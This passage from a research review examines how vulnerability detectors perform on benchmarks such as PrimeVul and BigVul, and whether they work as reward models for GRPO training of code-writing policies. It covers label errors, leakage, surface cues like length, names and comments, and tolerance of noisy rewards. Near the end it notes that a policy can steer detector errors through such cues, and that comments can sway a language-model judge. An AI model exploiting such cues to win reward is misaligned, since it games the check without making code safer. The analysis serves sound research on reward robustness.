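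The fourth step deals with leakage through time. In real use, a detector can learn only from past code, but under a random split it can train on the patched version of a function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable version. One commit to the QEMU emulator fixed the same flaw in several functions in the same way, and a random split put some of those functions in the training set and others in the test set.

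PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 secure functions in C and C++. Its full test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 secure ones, so 2.7% are vulnerable.

Some leakage is still possible. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found no hash shared between the training, validation and test pairs, but this check misses a copy with even one renamed variable. The date split also can't keep test samples out of a language model's pretraining data. *VulKey* (2026) found 13 of 435 PrimeVul test samples in the training corpus of StarCoder, an open code model.

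### What happened to StarCoder2

Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five open code models as detectors. The results for StarCoder2-7B show how much depends on the data:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Pairs right | Pairs reversed | Reward gap on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26% | 35.23% | 2.18% | 0.33 |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09% | 0.89% | 0.53% | 0.00 |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05% | 2.30% | 1.24% | 0.01 |

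The often-quoted fall in F1 from 68.26% to 3.09% is for a model trained on BigVul. Training on PrimeVul raised F1 to 18.05%, which is a fairer measure of what such a detector can learn from better data.

Class balance can't account for the fall in F1. An F1 of 68% requires a detection rate of at least 52%, whatever the balance. On PrimeVul, the published accuracy and F1 imply that the BigVul-trained model found about 12 of the 695 vulnerable functions, or 1.7%. After training on PrimeVul, it found about 85, or 12%, with a false alarm rate of 0.6%. Ding and colleagues changed the labels and dates and removed duplicates at the same time, so their comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. Exact copies made up only about an eighth of BigVul's vulnerable test functions, so the other changes must have mattered a great deal.

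StarCoder2's accuracy on PrimeVul, 97.0%, gave no warning of any of this.

Ding and colleagues' Vulnerability Detection Score is the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when its false alarm rate is capped, here at 0.5%. On PrimeVul's test set, that cap allows 126 false alarms. At that cap, StarCoder2 missed 89.6% of the vulnerable functions and caught 72. The other four models missed between 89% and 92%.

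More elaborate training hardly helped. Ding and colleagues trained UniXcoder, a smaller model, with penalties up to 40 times as heavy for missed vulnerabilities. F1 rose by a few points because the model flagged more code, but it still missed about nine in ten vulnerable functions at the capped false alarm rate. Training it to represent vulnerable and secure code more distinctly also made no real difference.

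### Pairs and the comparison with guessing

The table also shows that pairwise testing does not make up for a bad dataset. StarCoder2 had a reward gap of 0.33 on BigVul's own pairs but almost none on PrimeVul.

On PrimeVul's full test set, StarCoder2's detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by about 0.12, but most secure functions there have no closely matching vulnerable version. When the secure functions are patched versions of the vulnerable ones, the difference is 0.01, and this figure matters more for GRPO.

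Larger models did a little better. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 12.94% of the pairs right, compared with 22.70% for a simulated random guesser, and Ding and colleagues concluded that it was no better than guessing. That conclusion slightly understates GPT-4's performance. GPT-4 got about 73 of the 564 pairs right and reversed about 47, so when it gave the two functions different verdicts, it was right more often than wrong. The random guesser got more pairs right only because it gave different verdicts far more often. GPT-4's reward gap was about 0.05, which is small but probably not zero.

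### Detector scores since 2024

Progress on the pairs has been slow. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, on 200 PrimeVul pairs, showing them one function at a time. The models got between 7% and 18% of the pairs right, and several did worse than GPT-4 had two years earlier. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 17%.

They also tested 68 models on 1,000 C and C++ pairs from several sources. For 37 of the models, the reward gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the best model's gap was 0.22. Security training didn't help; seven models that others had tuned for security had gaps between −0.03 and +0.04. All these tests used a single prompt and no tools, so they measure one quick reading of an isolated function.

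More elaborate systems have done somewhat better. *MetaVul* (2026) describes an automated search for better harnesses, the instructions and procedures around a language model. With GPT-4o, a harness from this search got 103 of 435 pairs right (23.7%), while the starting harness got 74 and the next-best published method got 81. The researchers tried six promising harnesses on GPT-4o, so if 103 was the best of six test results, it slightly overstates that harness's accuracy.

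*Reva* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that detects vulnerabilities from a language model's internal activations instead of a written verdict. In cross-validation on PrimeVul's training pairs, a probe on GLM-5.3-Flash was 66.2% accurate, which on balanced pairs means a reward gap of 0.32.

This fits Cichoń and Dmitruk's finding that simple probes typically ranked the vulnerable function above its patch in 78% of pairs of nearly equal length. Written verdicts from six of the same models did so in only 50% to 57% of all pairs. The models evidently contain some information about which function is vulnerable even when their verdicts are useless. But the probes were close to chance when a patch removed code, so they may mainly have recognised additions typical of patches.

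These results are hard to compare because the tests differ:

| Detector | Test functions | Share vulnerable | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B, fine-tuned | PrimeVul's full test set | 2.7% (near natural rate) | F1 of 18.05% |
| GPT-4 with reasoning | 564 test pairs | 50% | 12.94% of pairs right |
| Seven prompted models | 200 of 435 test pairs | 50% | 7% to 18% of pairs right |
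| GPT-4o with *MetaVul*'s harness | 435 test pairs | 50% | 23.7% of pairs right |
| *Reva* with GLM-5.3-Flash | Training pairs, cross-validated | 50% | 66.2% of functions right |

Flagging every function gives an F1 of 67% on the pairs but only 5% on the full test set. SecCoderX's reward model may therefore not be much better than StarCoder2, even though its F1 of 62.0% on PrimeVul is much higher. The released dataset also has only 435 test pairs, compared with 564 in Ding and colleagues' paper, so scores from 2024 and 2026 cover slightly different functions.

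The detectors compared in *VulTriage* (2026) also differ in their training. They include classifiers fine-tuned on all of PrimeVul's training data, classifiers fine-tuned only on its pairs, and a ready-made LineVul model. The first group tends to label all code as not vulnerable, because vulnerable code is rare in its training data.

The same method can get very different scores. VulTrial, which has four language-model agents argue over the code as if in court, got 18.6% of the 435 pairs right with GPT-4o. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports scores between 8.3% and 10.6% for the competing language-model methods, including VulTrial.

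The best published result that Cichoń and Dmitruk found, far above the rest, was 64% of the 435 pairs correct. It came from a group of agents that first writes out how the code should behave and then checks it. No single model they list comes close when given only the function.

### SecCodePRM's 93.66%

*SecCodePRM* reports an even higher score for a trained detector. Its model, which scores code step by step, classified both functions correctly in 93.66% of PrimeVul pairs and labeled both safe in the other 6.34%. It never flagged a patched function, so the reward gap is 0.94. If this result holds up, a seven-billion-parameter model can do almost perfectly what much larger models can barely do.

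The model's other results make it surprising that it flagged no patched functions. On SVEN, which also consists of vulnerable functions and their patches, its reward gap was 0.44. When it labelled individual steps of PrimeVul functions, its F1 was only 55.7%, so it often marked the wrong steps or missed the right ones.

One possible explanation is the way SecCodePRM's developers divided code into steps. They split each function at blank lines and then merged small fragments, such as a lone `return 0;` or a variable declaration, with a neighbouring step. But they merged two steps only if both had the same label. Suppose a vulnerable function ends like this:

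```c
memcpy(buf, src, len);

return 0;
```

The patch limits the number of bytes that `memcpy` copies. In the vulnerable version, the first step is labelled "vulnerable" and the second "secure", so they stay separate. In the patched version, every step is labelled "secure", so the two steps become one. After this processing, a separate `return 0;` following another step occurs only in vulnerable functions. A detector that receives the step boundaries could learn to look for these separate steps and ignore the call to `memcpy`.

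That shortcut would produce the same pattern of errors as the published result. The detector would raise no false alarms, because patched functions would never contain a leftover, and it would miss only the vulnerable functions without one.

*SecCodePRM* doesn't specify, even in the appendix, whether complete test functions went through this merging or were split at blank lines. It introduces the whole procedure as a way to "train and evaluate" the model, but elsewhere it describes merging as part of training and splitting at blank lines as the method for new code.

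There are also reasons to doubt that merging explains everything. A leftover appears only when the right kind of fragment is next to a changed step, which seems unlikely to happen in 94% of vulnerable functions. If the developers had processed SVEN the same way, its score should also have benefited.

The SecCodePRM paper's dataset table lists 7,305 training pairs and 854 test pairs from PrimeVul. Those pairs would contain 8,159 vulnerable functions, but all of PrimeVul has only 6,968. The 93.66% result also doesn't correspond to a whole number of pairs out of 854, 564 or 435. It is therefore unclear which functions the test used, or whether it kept PrimeVul's date split and removal of duplicates. SecCodePRM was also trained on several collections that draw on public security fixes, and the paper describes no step to remove functions that appear in more than one of them.

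The scores of LLMxCPG, a competing detector, are similarly odd. Its accuracy (72.5%) and F1 (62.06%) on the same benchmark imply that it also had no false alarms, if half the functions were vulnerable. But its published scores on SVEN imply a false alarm rate of about 73%. The two rates may differ because the test sets were composed differently, but in that case LLMxCPG and SecCodePRM weren't compared on the same data.

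Most of the other baselines can't be used to check the test, because their scores match those that Ding and colleagues published for their own 564 pairs. One exception is a general process reward model from the Qwen family, which got 3.41% of pairs right and reversed 3.17%. This suggests the test was not trivially easy for a model without security training, but there may still be a shortcut that a model would learn only by training on merged steps.

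A fairly easy experiment could resolve much of this. It would remove any function that appears in SecCodePRM's training data from the 435 released test pairs, then run SecCodePRM on the rest, splitting the code only at blank lines. Until someone does this, the 93.66% figure is weak evidence that learned detectors can distinguish vulnerable functions from patched ones.

### From C functions to short generated programs

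A policy's rollouts differ from PrimeVul in length, language and type of weakness. According to *SecCodePRM*, the functions in its PrimeVul pairs average about 1,500 tokens and are all in C or C++, while the customer lookup is a few lines of Python. *SecCodePRM*'s list of CWE types for PrimeVul doesn't include SQL injection or command injection, so even a perfect score on PrimeVul wouldn't show whether the detector judges a concatenated query correctly.

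Detectors have often done badly on unfamiliar code. Chakraborty and colleagues trained their version of Devign, a detector based on code graphs, on functions from FFmpeg and QEMU, then tested it on the ReVeal dataset. Although both datasets contain real C and C++ code, Devign's precision was only 10.7%, compared with 9% for flagging at random. Retraining on ReVeal raised precision to 34.6%. The reward gap for Pahwa and colleagues' reviewer, Blue, also shrank by more than half on unseen web applications.

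Short programs could still be easier to judge. PrimeVul's pairs are hard to tell apart because the two functions must share at least 80% of their text, while two rollouts may use quite different approaches, one of them plainly unsafe. A short program also often contains all the code that determines whether it is safe, whereas the safety of a function from a large project may depend on checks elsewhere.

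The little direct evidence available suggests that detectors do better on programs written by language models. GPT-5.2 had a reward gap of 0.09 on Cichoń and Dmitruk's C and C++ pairs, but 0.22 when Le and colleagues tested it on programs that GPT models had written for CWEval. The small Qwen model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned had a gap of 0.66 on Python programs written by language models, far better than every PrimeVul result except SecCodePRM's. But it was trained on short snippets, which resemble those programs more than PrimeVul's functions do.

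Detectors may also be less accurate on very short code. SecCodePRM's accuracy on PreciseBugs fell sharply for the shortest snippets. The SecCodePRM paper attributes this to the small number of such examples, which is plausible, but with so few examples the model's accuracy on code of that length is unknown.

Le and colleagues' experiment suggests a better way to measure a detector before training starts. A team could sample many solutions to each of CWEval's 119 tasks from its policy, then compare the detector's predictions with the results of CWEval's tests, which identify the vulnerable programs. The sampled code would be in the policy's own style and in several languages, and would include secure and vulnerable solutions to the same prompt.

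## Noisy labels, missing context and surface cues

A detector that does well on one dataset and fails on another has probably learned something other than what makes code vulnerable. Much of this problem comes from the labels. Dataset builders usually find commits that fixed a security flaw, then label the old version of every changed function as vulnerable and the unchanged functions as secure. This method requires little reading of code, so it can produce hundreds of thousands of labelled functions.

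### How a renamed variable becomes a vulnerability

Suppose a commit with the message "Fix buffer overflow in copy_name" makes these changes to a C file:

```diff
-void copy_name(char *dst, const char *src) {
-    strcpy(dst, src);
+void copy_name(char *dst, size_t size, const char *src) {
+    snprintf(dst, size, "%s", src);
 }

 void greet(const char *user) {
     char name[32];
-    copy_name(name, user);
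+    copy_name(name, sizeof name, user);
     printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
 }

 int count_users(const struct user *u) {
-    int n = 0;
-    for (; u; u = u->next) n++;
-    return n;
+    int total = 0;
+    for (; u; u = u->next) total++;
+    return total;
 }
```

The old `copy_name` copies a name into the buffer without checking whether it fits. `greet` changed only because it has to pass the new argument. In `count_users`, the programmer renamed `n` to `total` while tidying up.

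The labelling rule marks the old versions of all three functions as vulnerable. If the dataset also includes the new versions as secure, it contains two copies of `count_users` that behave identically but have opposite labels. A detector can learn from them only to associate `n` with vulnerable code and `total` with secure code. If the file has another overflow that nobody has reported, the function containing it enters the dataset as secure.

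### How many labels are wrong

Three teams have checked samples of "vulnerable" labels by hand. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) accepted a label if the code was relevant to the reported vulnerability, without testing whether anyone could exploit it. *DiverseVul* (2023) introduced one of the largest datasets built by the rule above and includes an audit of 50 of its functions. For the most thorough check, in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), two security researchers spent more than 150 hours on 300 functions, 100 from each of three datasets, reading the commit and any public report of the flaw.

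The table shows the share of "vulnerable" labels that each audit found correct.

| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | *DiverseVul* | Risse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 80% | | 47% |
| BigVul | 54% | | 39% |
| D2A | 29% | | |
| DiverseVul | | 60% | 65% |

D2A, the worst of the four, takes its labels from static analyser warnings that disappeared after a bug fix.

The two audits of Devign reached different results partly because they used different standards. Croft and colleagues accepted a vulnerable label if the function called another function known to be vulnerable, so they would have accepted the label on `greet`. Risse and colleagues would have rejected it, because fixing `copy_name` also makes `greet` safe. Risse and colleagues suggest that the results also differ because the earlier audit included functions labelled secure, but Croft and colleagues write that they checked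 only functions labelled vulnerable.

Risse and colleagues also recorded why labels were wrong. Of the 146 wrong labels, 71 were on functions like `greet`, which changed only as a consequence of the real fix. Another 34 were on functions like `count_users`, where the edits were unrelated, such as changed spacing or comments. The other 41 came from commits that the dataset builders had mistaken for security fixes. Most of those were in Devign, whose builders found commits by searching commit messages for keywords. PrimeVul's stricter rule would exclude `greet` and `count_users`, and would include `copy_name` only if the public description of the flaw named that function.

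These audits cast doubt on some very high scores. The best published F1 on BigVul is 96%, which requires a detection rate of at least 93%. If only about 39% of BigVul's "vulnerable" functions are really vulnerable, most of the functions that this detector and the labels both marked as vulnerable were not. A perfect detector would have scored far lower. The 39% comes from a sample of 100, but no plausible sampling error would close the gap between the two detectors' scores.

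Wrong labels also make detectors worse. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection (Experience Paper)* (2023) reports that label errors reduced F1 by an average of 20.7% in the worst case, and that two data-cleaning methods improved performance by an average of 10.4%. Croft and colleagues found that up to 47% of a dataset's labels were inconsistent. They couldn't train an effective classifier on D2A until they removed its inconsistent entries.

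A reward model trained by reinforcement learning is exposed to the same errors. SecCoderX's reward model was rewarded for matching the dataset's label, so a wrong label on a function like `count_users` would have rewarded it for reporting a flaw that wasn't there. None of the three audits covers R2Vul, the dataset used for this training.

### Functions that nobody can judge alone

Even a correct label may depend on information missing from the detector's input. The old `copy_name` overflows only if some caller passes a name that is too long. If every caller checked the length first, the same code would be safe. A detector that receives only `copy_name` can't distinguish the two cases.

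Risse and colleagues re-examined the 151 functions they had confirmed as vulnerable and found that the function's code alone was never enough to establish the flaw. In 43% to 52% of cases, depending on the dataset, it was also necessary to know about another function that the code called. In 40% to 47%, it was necessary to know what arguments callers passed in. The remaining cases required information about type definitions, global variables or the system running the program. For example, a TensorFlow Lite function divides by an argument called `num_splits` and crashes if the argument is zero, but its callers might already rule that out.

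They also tried the reverse with 90 functions labelled secure. For 82 of them, they could invent a surrounding program in which the function would cause a vulnerability. Yet 88% of the 81 papers they surveyed, all from leading venues between 2020 and 2024, treat detection as a yes-or-no question about a single function.

The two researchers agreed on 98% of their judgments about context, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of labelling. But the study's standard is demanding, because many C functions will crash if a caller passes a null pointer, so it is fairly easy to invent a bad context. When a check could have gone in either the caller or the called function, Risse and colleagues counted only the called function as vulnerable, and such a function almost certainly depends on its callers. A detector also doesn't need certainty to be useful as a reward. A function that divides by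 an unchecked argument is riskier than one that checks it, and a detector could learn to rank the two correctly without seeing a caller.

A common way to settle the question is to assume that any argument may come from an attacker. Under that assumption, the old `copy_name` is vulnerable, but so are many ordinary functions. The same assumption may explain cases where a prompted model flags both a function and its patched version, as GPT-5.2 often did.

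### Whether complete programs escape the problem

Missing context should be less of a problem for rollouts. A whole program includes the callers, and if the policy writes a single function, the prompt may specify where the input comes from. Most functions that this code calls belong to well-known libraries, whose behaviour a language model has probably learned. Risse and colleagues suggest that the problem "may be much less pronounced" for whole files and modules, but they haven't tested this.

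The scorer has to receive that context, though. An LLM judge can read the prompt, but a detector that receives only the code, or the code and a CWE, has to score the code without information about where the input comes from. Some rollouts, such as answers to CyberSecEval's autocomplete prompts, are also fragments by design.

A program can be hard to judge even when all of its code is available. CWEval's tasks are short and self-contained, yet GPT-5.2 judged the programs far better from records of what they did than from their code. The information it lacked when it had only the code was mostly about the programs' behaviour, which a reader could in principle have worked out from the code.

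A detector trained on functions without their callers may also misjudge complete programs. Suppose a rollout checks that a name has at most 31 characters and then calls the old `copy_name`. The program is safe, and the detector is given enough code to confirm it. But nothing in its training taught it to look for the check, so it may flag the call to `strcpy` anyway.

Risse and colleagues suggest giving detectors in general the whole repository as context, or letting them abstain. Abstaining would leave few functions to judge, since none of the 151 vulnerable ones could be judged without more context. They consider a third approach much stronger, in which the detector writes a test that exploits the flaw in its real context. FALCON does something close to this.

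### What a classifier can do by counting words

If a function's code alone rarely shows whether it is vulnerable, the high scores need another explanation. Risse and colleagues trained and tested a simple classifier in 30 minutes on a laptop, using only how often each word appears in a function. It had no information about word order, so it couldn't tell whether a check came before or after the operation it protects.

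The last column below, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset, is the F1 of a detector that flags everything.

| Dataset | Best published F1 | F1 from word counts | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Word counts are somewhat related to security because they include calls to risky functions such as `strcpy`, but they can't show whether a particular call is safe. Duplicates in BigVul may also have raised the score.

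The Devign result means less than it seems to, because nearly half of that dataset is labelled vulnerable. Flagging every function would score higher than the word-count classifier and almost as high as the best published detector. Accuracy is a better measure for this dataset. The classifier got 63% of functions right, compared with 68% for the best detector.

Word counts were almost useless on DiverseVul, so the published detectors must be using something else. Risse and colleagues call misleading correlations the only plausible explanation for detectors' good performance, but acknowledge that they haven't proved the published detectors rely on such correlations.

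Results on unfamiliar projects suggest that the extra information is often specific to the projects in the training data. In *DiverseVul*, a detector based on CodeBERT found 37% of the vulnerable functions in a random test split, with a false alarm rate of 5%. On projects outside its training data, it found 11%, with a false alarm rate of 3%. The reward gap fell from 0.32 to 0.08.

### Length, names and edits that change nothing

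Length is one of the simplest surface cues. *SecCodePRM* reports that vulnerable functions in BigVul average 720 tokens and secure ones 256. In PrimeVul's unpaired data, the averages are 1,508 and 342. A gap is expected, because a long function has more places for a flaw and more lines for a commit to touch. But length can't show whether a particular function is safe, and a reward model that relied on it would favour short rollouts. *SecCodePRM* excludes both datasets from training for this reason.

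Names are another cue. Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, describe a function with a memory leak that a CodeBERT detector gave a 95% probability of being vulnerable. After they renamed three variables, the probability fell to 23%, although the leak remained.

Random renaming had little effect on the scores. Rahman and colleagues lowered them by choosing names that were common in training functions with the opposite label, which reduced CodeBERT's F1 on BigVul from 0.36 to 0.21. Adding library calls that never run, chosen in the same way, reduced it to 0.10, about what a detector would score by flagging every function.

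In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) tested five detectors on SARD, a collection of mostly small C and C++ programs with annotated flaws. Some of their edits to the programs left the flaw in place, and others removed it, for example by enlarging a buffer to fit the data. Only the edits that removed the flaw should have changed a detector's verdict.

Some harmless edits greatly reduced recall. Adding a condition that can never be true, such as `if(0==1) return;`, reduced recall by 29% for DeepWukong and 21% for ReVeal, both of which analyse code as a graph. An empty print statement reduced ReVeal's recall by 18%. The likely cause is that SARD's repaired examples often contain an added impossible condition such as `if(5!=5)`, which Das and colleagues found in 326 files. The detectors had apparently learned to treat impossible conditions as a sign that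 a flaw had been repaired.

DeepDFA, which analyzes only how data flows through a program, was almost unaffected by either edit. But it still classified the code as vulnerable after about nine in ten repairs, averaged over ten types of flaw. A reward model has to detect when the policy fixes a flaw, as well as ignore irrelevant changes.

None of the other detectors did very well either. Across all five, the "vulnerable" verdict stayed the same after about 84% of repairs. LineVul never changed its verdict, whether an edit repaired the flaw or altered only the code around it, so its results were the same as those of a program that always outputs "vulnerable".

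These detectors are older and smaller than the language models now used as reward models, and SARD's programs are simpler than real code. But Das and colleagues found that the same harmless edits affected ReVeal on real code from FFmpeg and QEMU.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found in *ALIBI* that comments in code can change a language model's verdict, even though they don't affect what the program does.

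### How well the remedies work

Pairing each vulnerable function with its patch removes the crudest cues, because both come from the same project and use mostly the same names. Their lengths are also close. *SecCodePRM* counts an average of 1,491 tokens for the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's paired training data and 1,528 for the patched ones. But fixes tend to add code, and a detector can learn to recognise the additions. Detectors trained on SARD, which also pairs flawed programs with repaired ones, learned to recognise the style of the repair. Pairing does not correct wrong labels either, since a mislabelled function and its patch, like the two versions of `count_users`, can still make a perfect pair.

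Causal training tries to cancel out a known cue. The method that Rahman and colleagues developed, CausalVul, gives the classifier two inputs. One is r, the usual numerical representation of the function it has to judge. The other is M, a representation of a different training function with the same label and many of the same names. The two functions share names but usually not the flaw, so the classifier should learn to take its information about names from M. To judge a new function, CausalVul combines r with the representations of 40 random training functions and averages the predictions:

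P(vulnerable) = (1/40) Σᵢ P(vulnerable | r, Mᵢ)

The names in the 40 functions vary, so their influence should roughly cancel out.

On ordinary test data, the best version of the method for each model raised F1 by 3 to 5 points on Devign and by 2 to 3 points on BigVul. The gain was sometimes much larger on code with misleading library calls, where the F1 of one model, UniXcoder, rose from 0.35 to 0.57 on Devign. But on BigVul no version scored above 0.14 on such code, and two versions made another model, GraphCodeBERT, worse on Devign. The method works only for cues that someone has already identified, and nobody has a complete list of them.

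Written reasoning might help because a model that has to explain a flaw must at least name one. In SecCoderX, adding written analyses to the training data clearly raised the reward model's average F1. The evidence from prompting is weaker. On PrimeVul's pairs, GPT-4's reward gap was 0.03 with two worked examples and 0.05 with step-by-step reasoning instead. For GPT-3.5, the gap fell from 0.03 to 0.01. With reasoning, both models gave the two functions different verdicts more often, but they were not much better at choosing which one was vulnerable. Reasoning also cannot supply information about callers that the model never received.

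Comments seem the easiest cue to remove, since deleting them doesn't change the program's behaviour. SecCodePRM removed any step that contained only comments from its data. Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject deleting all comments because earlier research found that comments help language models detect vulnerabilities. They found that telling the detector to ignore comments gave limited protection, and that using a separate model to remove only the comments whose claims can't be verified from the code worked much better. In training, this would add another model call for each rollout that contains comments.

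## How much detector error a reward can tolerate

SecCoderX's reward model gets about 61% of its verdicts right on SVEN, which is poor for a tool that searches for vulnerabilities. It could still be a usable reward, because training can tolerate some wrong verdicts as long as secure code scores higher than vulnerable code on average. A small average difference can add up over a million rollouts. How much error is tolerable depends on the size of that difference and on whether the policy can influence the errors.

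### From error rates to advantages

Call the detection rate D and the false alarm rate F. With a reward of 1 for accepted code and 0 for flagged code, secure rollouts outscore vulnerable ones on average by

(1 − F) − (1 − D) = D − F

which is the reward gap. Subtracting the group mean leaves this difference intact, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, makes the expected advantage of secure over vulnerable code (D − F)/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q is the share of rollouts accepted.

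Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this result for verifiers in general and call the gap J. In their simplified model of GRPO, the share p of bad answers to a prompt changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides whether bad answers become rarer or more common. With any positive gap, they eventually disappear, and a small gap only makes this take longer. The model assumes that the policy already writes a good answer some of the time, and that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is good.

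### SecCoderX's reward gap

Wu and colleagues report precision and recall for their reward model but not its false alarm rate, which can be calculated from those figures and the sample sizes. The PrimeVul test has 870 functions, and the published percentages fit an even split of 435 vulnerable and 435 patched ones. With that split, a recall of 80.69% means the model flagged 351 vulnerable functions. A precision of 50.29% means it flagged 698 functions in all, so the other 347 were patched, a false alarm rate of 79.77%. The reward gap, which is recall minus the false alarm rate, is 4/435, or about 0.01, well within sampling error of zero.

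GPT-4.1 flagged 289 vulnerable and 241 patched functions, a gap of 0.11 between the two flag rates, although its F1 was lower. The table shows the same calculation for all four benchmarks. The SecCoderX paper does not report any of these gaps.

| Grader | PrimeVul | SVEN | ProSec | R2Vul | Average gap | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 57.7% |
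| SecCoderX's reward model | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 66.3% |

Training raised the reward model's average F1 by ten points but didn't change the average gap between its detection rate and its false alarm rate. The gap grew on R2Vul, the dataset that supplied the labels for the reward model's GRPO stage, and shrank on SVEN and ProSec. ProSec is the most relevant dataset here, because language models wrote its code and it covers the same five programming languages as SecCoderX's prompts. On ProSec, the trained model detected more of the vulnerable programs than the original Qwen3-8B (89% against 77%), but its false alarm rate was also higher (68% against 46%). Judged by the gap, the original model might have been at least as good a reward, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this by training a policy with it.

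### What normalisation does to a small gap

Suppose that 40% of rollouts are vulnerable, close to the rate for the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on CyberSecEval. If the reward model had the same error rates on rollouts as on each benchmark, the policy would receive the following signal:

| Error rates taken from | Rollouts accepted | Vulnerable share of accepted code | Expected advantage of secure over vulnerable code |
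|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect detector | 60% | 0% | 2.04 |
| SVEN | 30% | 21.5% | 0.50 |
| ProSec | 23% | 18.5% | 0.49 |
| PrimeVul | 20% | 38.9% | 0.02 |

At PrimeVul's rates, choosing the accepted code would hardly be better than choosing at random, since the vulnerable share would fall only from 40% to 39%. At SVEN's rates, that share would fall by almost half.

GRPO normalises the advantages to a standard deviation of 1 in every group with at least one accepted and one flagged rollout, so the policy's weights move about as far under a nearly useless detector as under a perfect one. With the nearly useless detector, most of that movement is random and unrelated to security. Over many groups, the random changes tend to cancel out, while the changes that favour secure code accumulate.

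The number of rollouts required grows roughly with the inverse square of the expected advantage. SVEN's rates would require about 16 times as many rollouts as a perfect detector, and PrimeVul's nearly 8,000 times as many. SecCoderX's 1.2 million rollouts would then carry about as much information about security as 73,000 perfectly graded ones at SVEN's rates, or 150 at PrimeVul's. These estimates are rough because they treat every error as independent.

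A small gap also makes security matter less relative to the rest of the reward. In SecCoderX's formula, a secure verdict adds 5.6 points for a rollout of normal length with a tree similarity of 0.8. At PrimeVul's rates, being secure would raise the expected score by 5.6 × 0.009, or about 0.05. Raising the tree similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it by about 0.04, so the policy would be rewarded almost as much for copying its old answer slightly more closely as for fixing a vulnerability. At SVEN's rates, being secure would raise the expected score by about 1.3.

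### Experiments with random errors

Researchers have tested how much error reinforcement learning tolerates by deliberately corrupting a reliable reward. Flipping each verdict with probability p makes the gap 1 − 2p. SecCoderX's gaps on SVEN and ProSec are therefore equivalent to flipping 38% to 40% of a perfect detector's verdicts, and its gap on PrimeVul is equivalent to flipping 49.5%.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with GRPO and corrupted the unit test results. As their model predicts, the policy improved when the gap was positive and got worse when it was negative. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that at a gap of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. With clean rewards, it scored 20.8.

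For a security reward, this suggests that a missed vulnerability does more harm than a false alarm. SecCoderX's reward model flags most code, so it errs toward false alarms, the less harmful mistake. But FALCON's developers feared that false alarms would lead to overly defensive programming, which a score for working code might not reveal.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 basic Python problems, rewarding each program for the share of three unit tests it passed. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results of every rollout in a randomly chosen share of the groups. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average validation score stayed within one percentage point of the score without reversals. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger. The score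 stayed within about two points at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%.

Reversing a whole group is a mild error because it turns every advantage into its exact opposite, which the correct groups can cancel. An error on one rollout also changes the mean and standard deviation that GRPO applies to the others. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of groups, the best validation score fell from 0.900 to 0.891, and when they reversed 10% of individual rollouts, it fell to 0.864. The errors of a detector that judges each rollout separately are probably more like the individual reversals, and SecCoderX's gaps correspond to far more than 10% of verdicts reversed.

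They also replaced the executed tests with language models that read the program and its tests and predicted which tests would pass. The policy's score rose from 0.487 to a peak of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, so it improved a good deal even with the weaker grader. Each result comes from a single run, and a security detector usually has no tests to read.

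Results from other models are less reassuring. Gupta and Joshi summarise experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped. The claim that a small positive gap only slows training also depends on nothing else constraining the policy. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, training with a penalty for moving away from the reference model settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a weaker reward leaves more bad answers however long training lasts.

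Knowing the error rates allows a correction, but it helps less than one might hope. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two. The more direct one amounts to replacing the reward r with

(r − (1 − D)) / (D − F)

which averages 1 for secure code and 0 for vulnerable code. GRPO's normalisation would cancel this change, so the trainer has to apply it afterwards. Even then, the same rescaling applies to all rollouts, and Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, describe the effect as a change in the learning rate. At SVEN's rates the correction multiplies everything by about four, errors included. It can't identify which verdicts were wrong.

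### Errors that the policy can steer

Real detectors' errors are systematic rather than random, meaning that they depend on some feature of the code, such as its length, names or comments. The policy controls all of these features.

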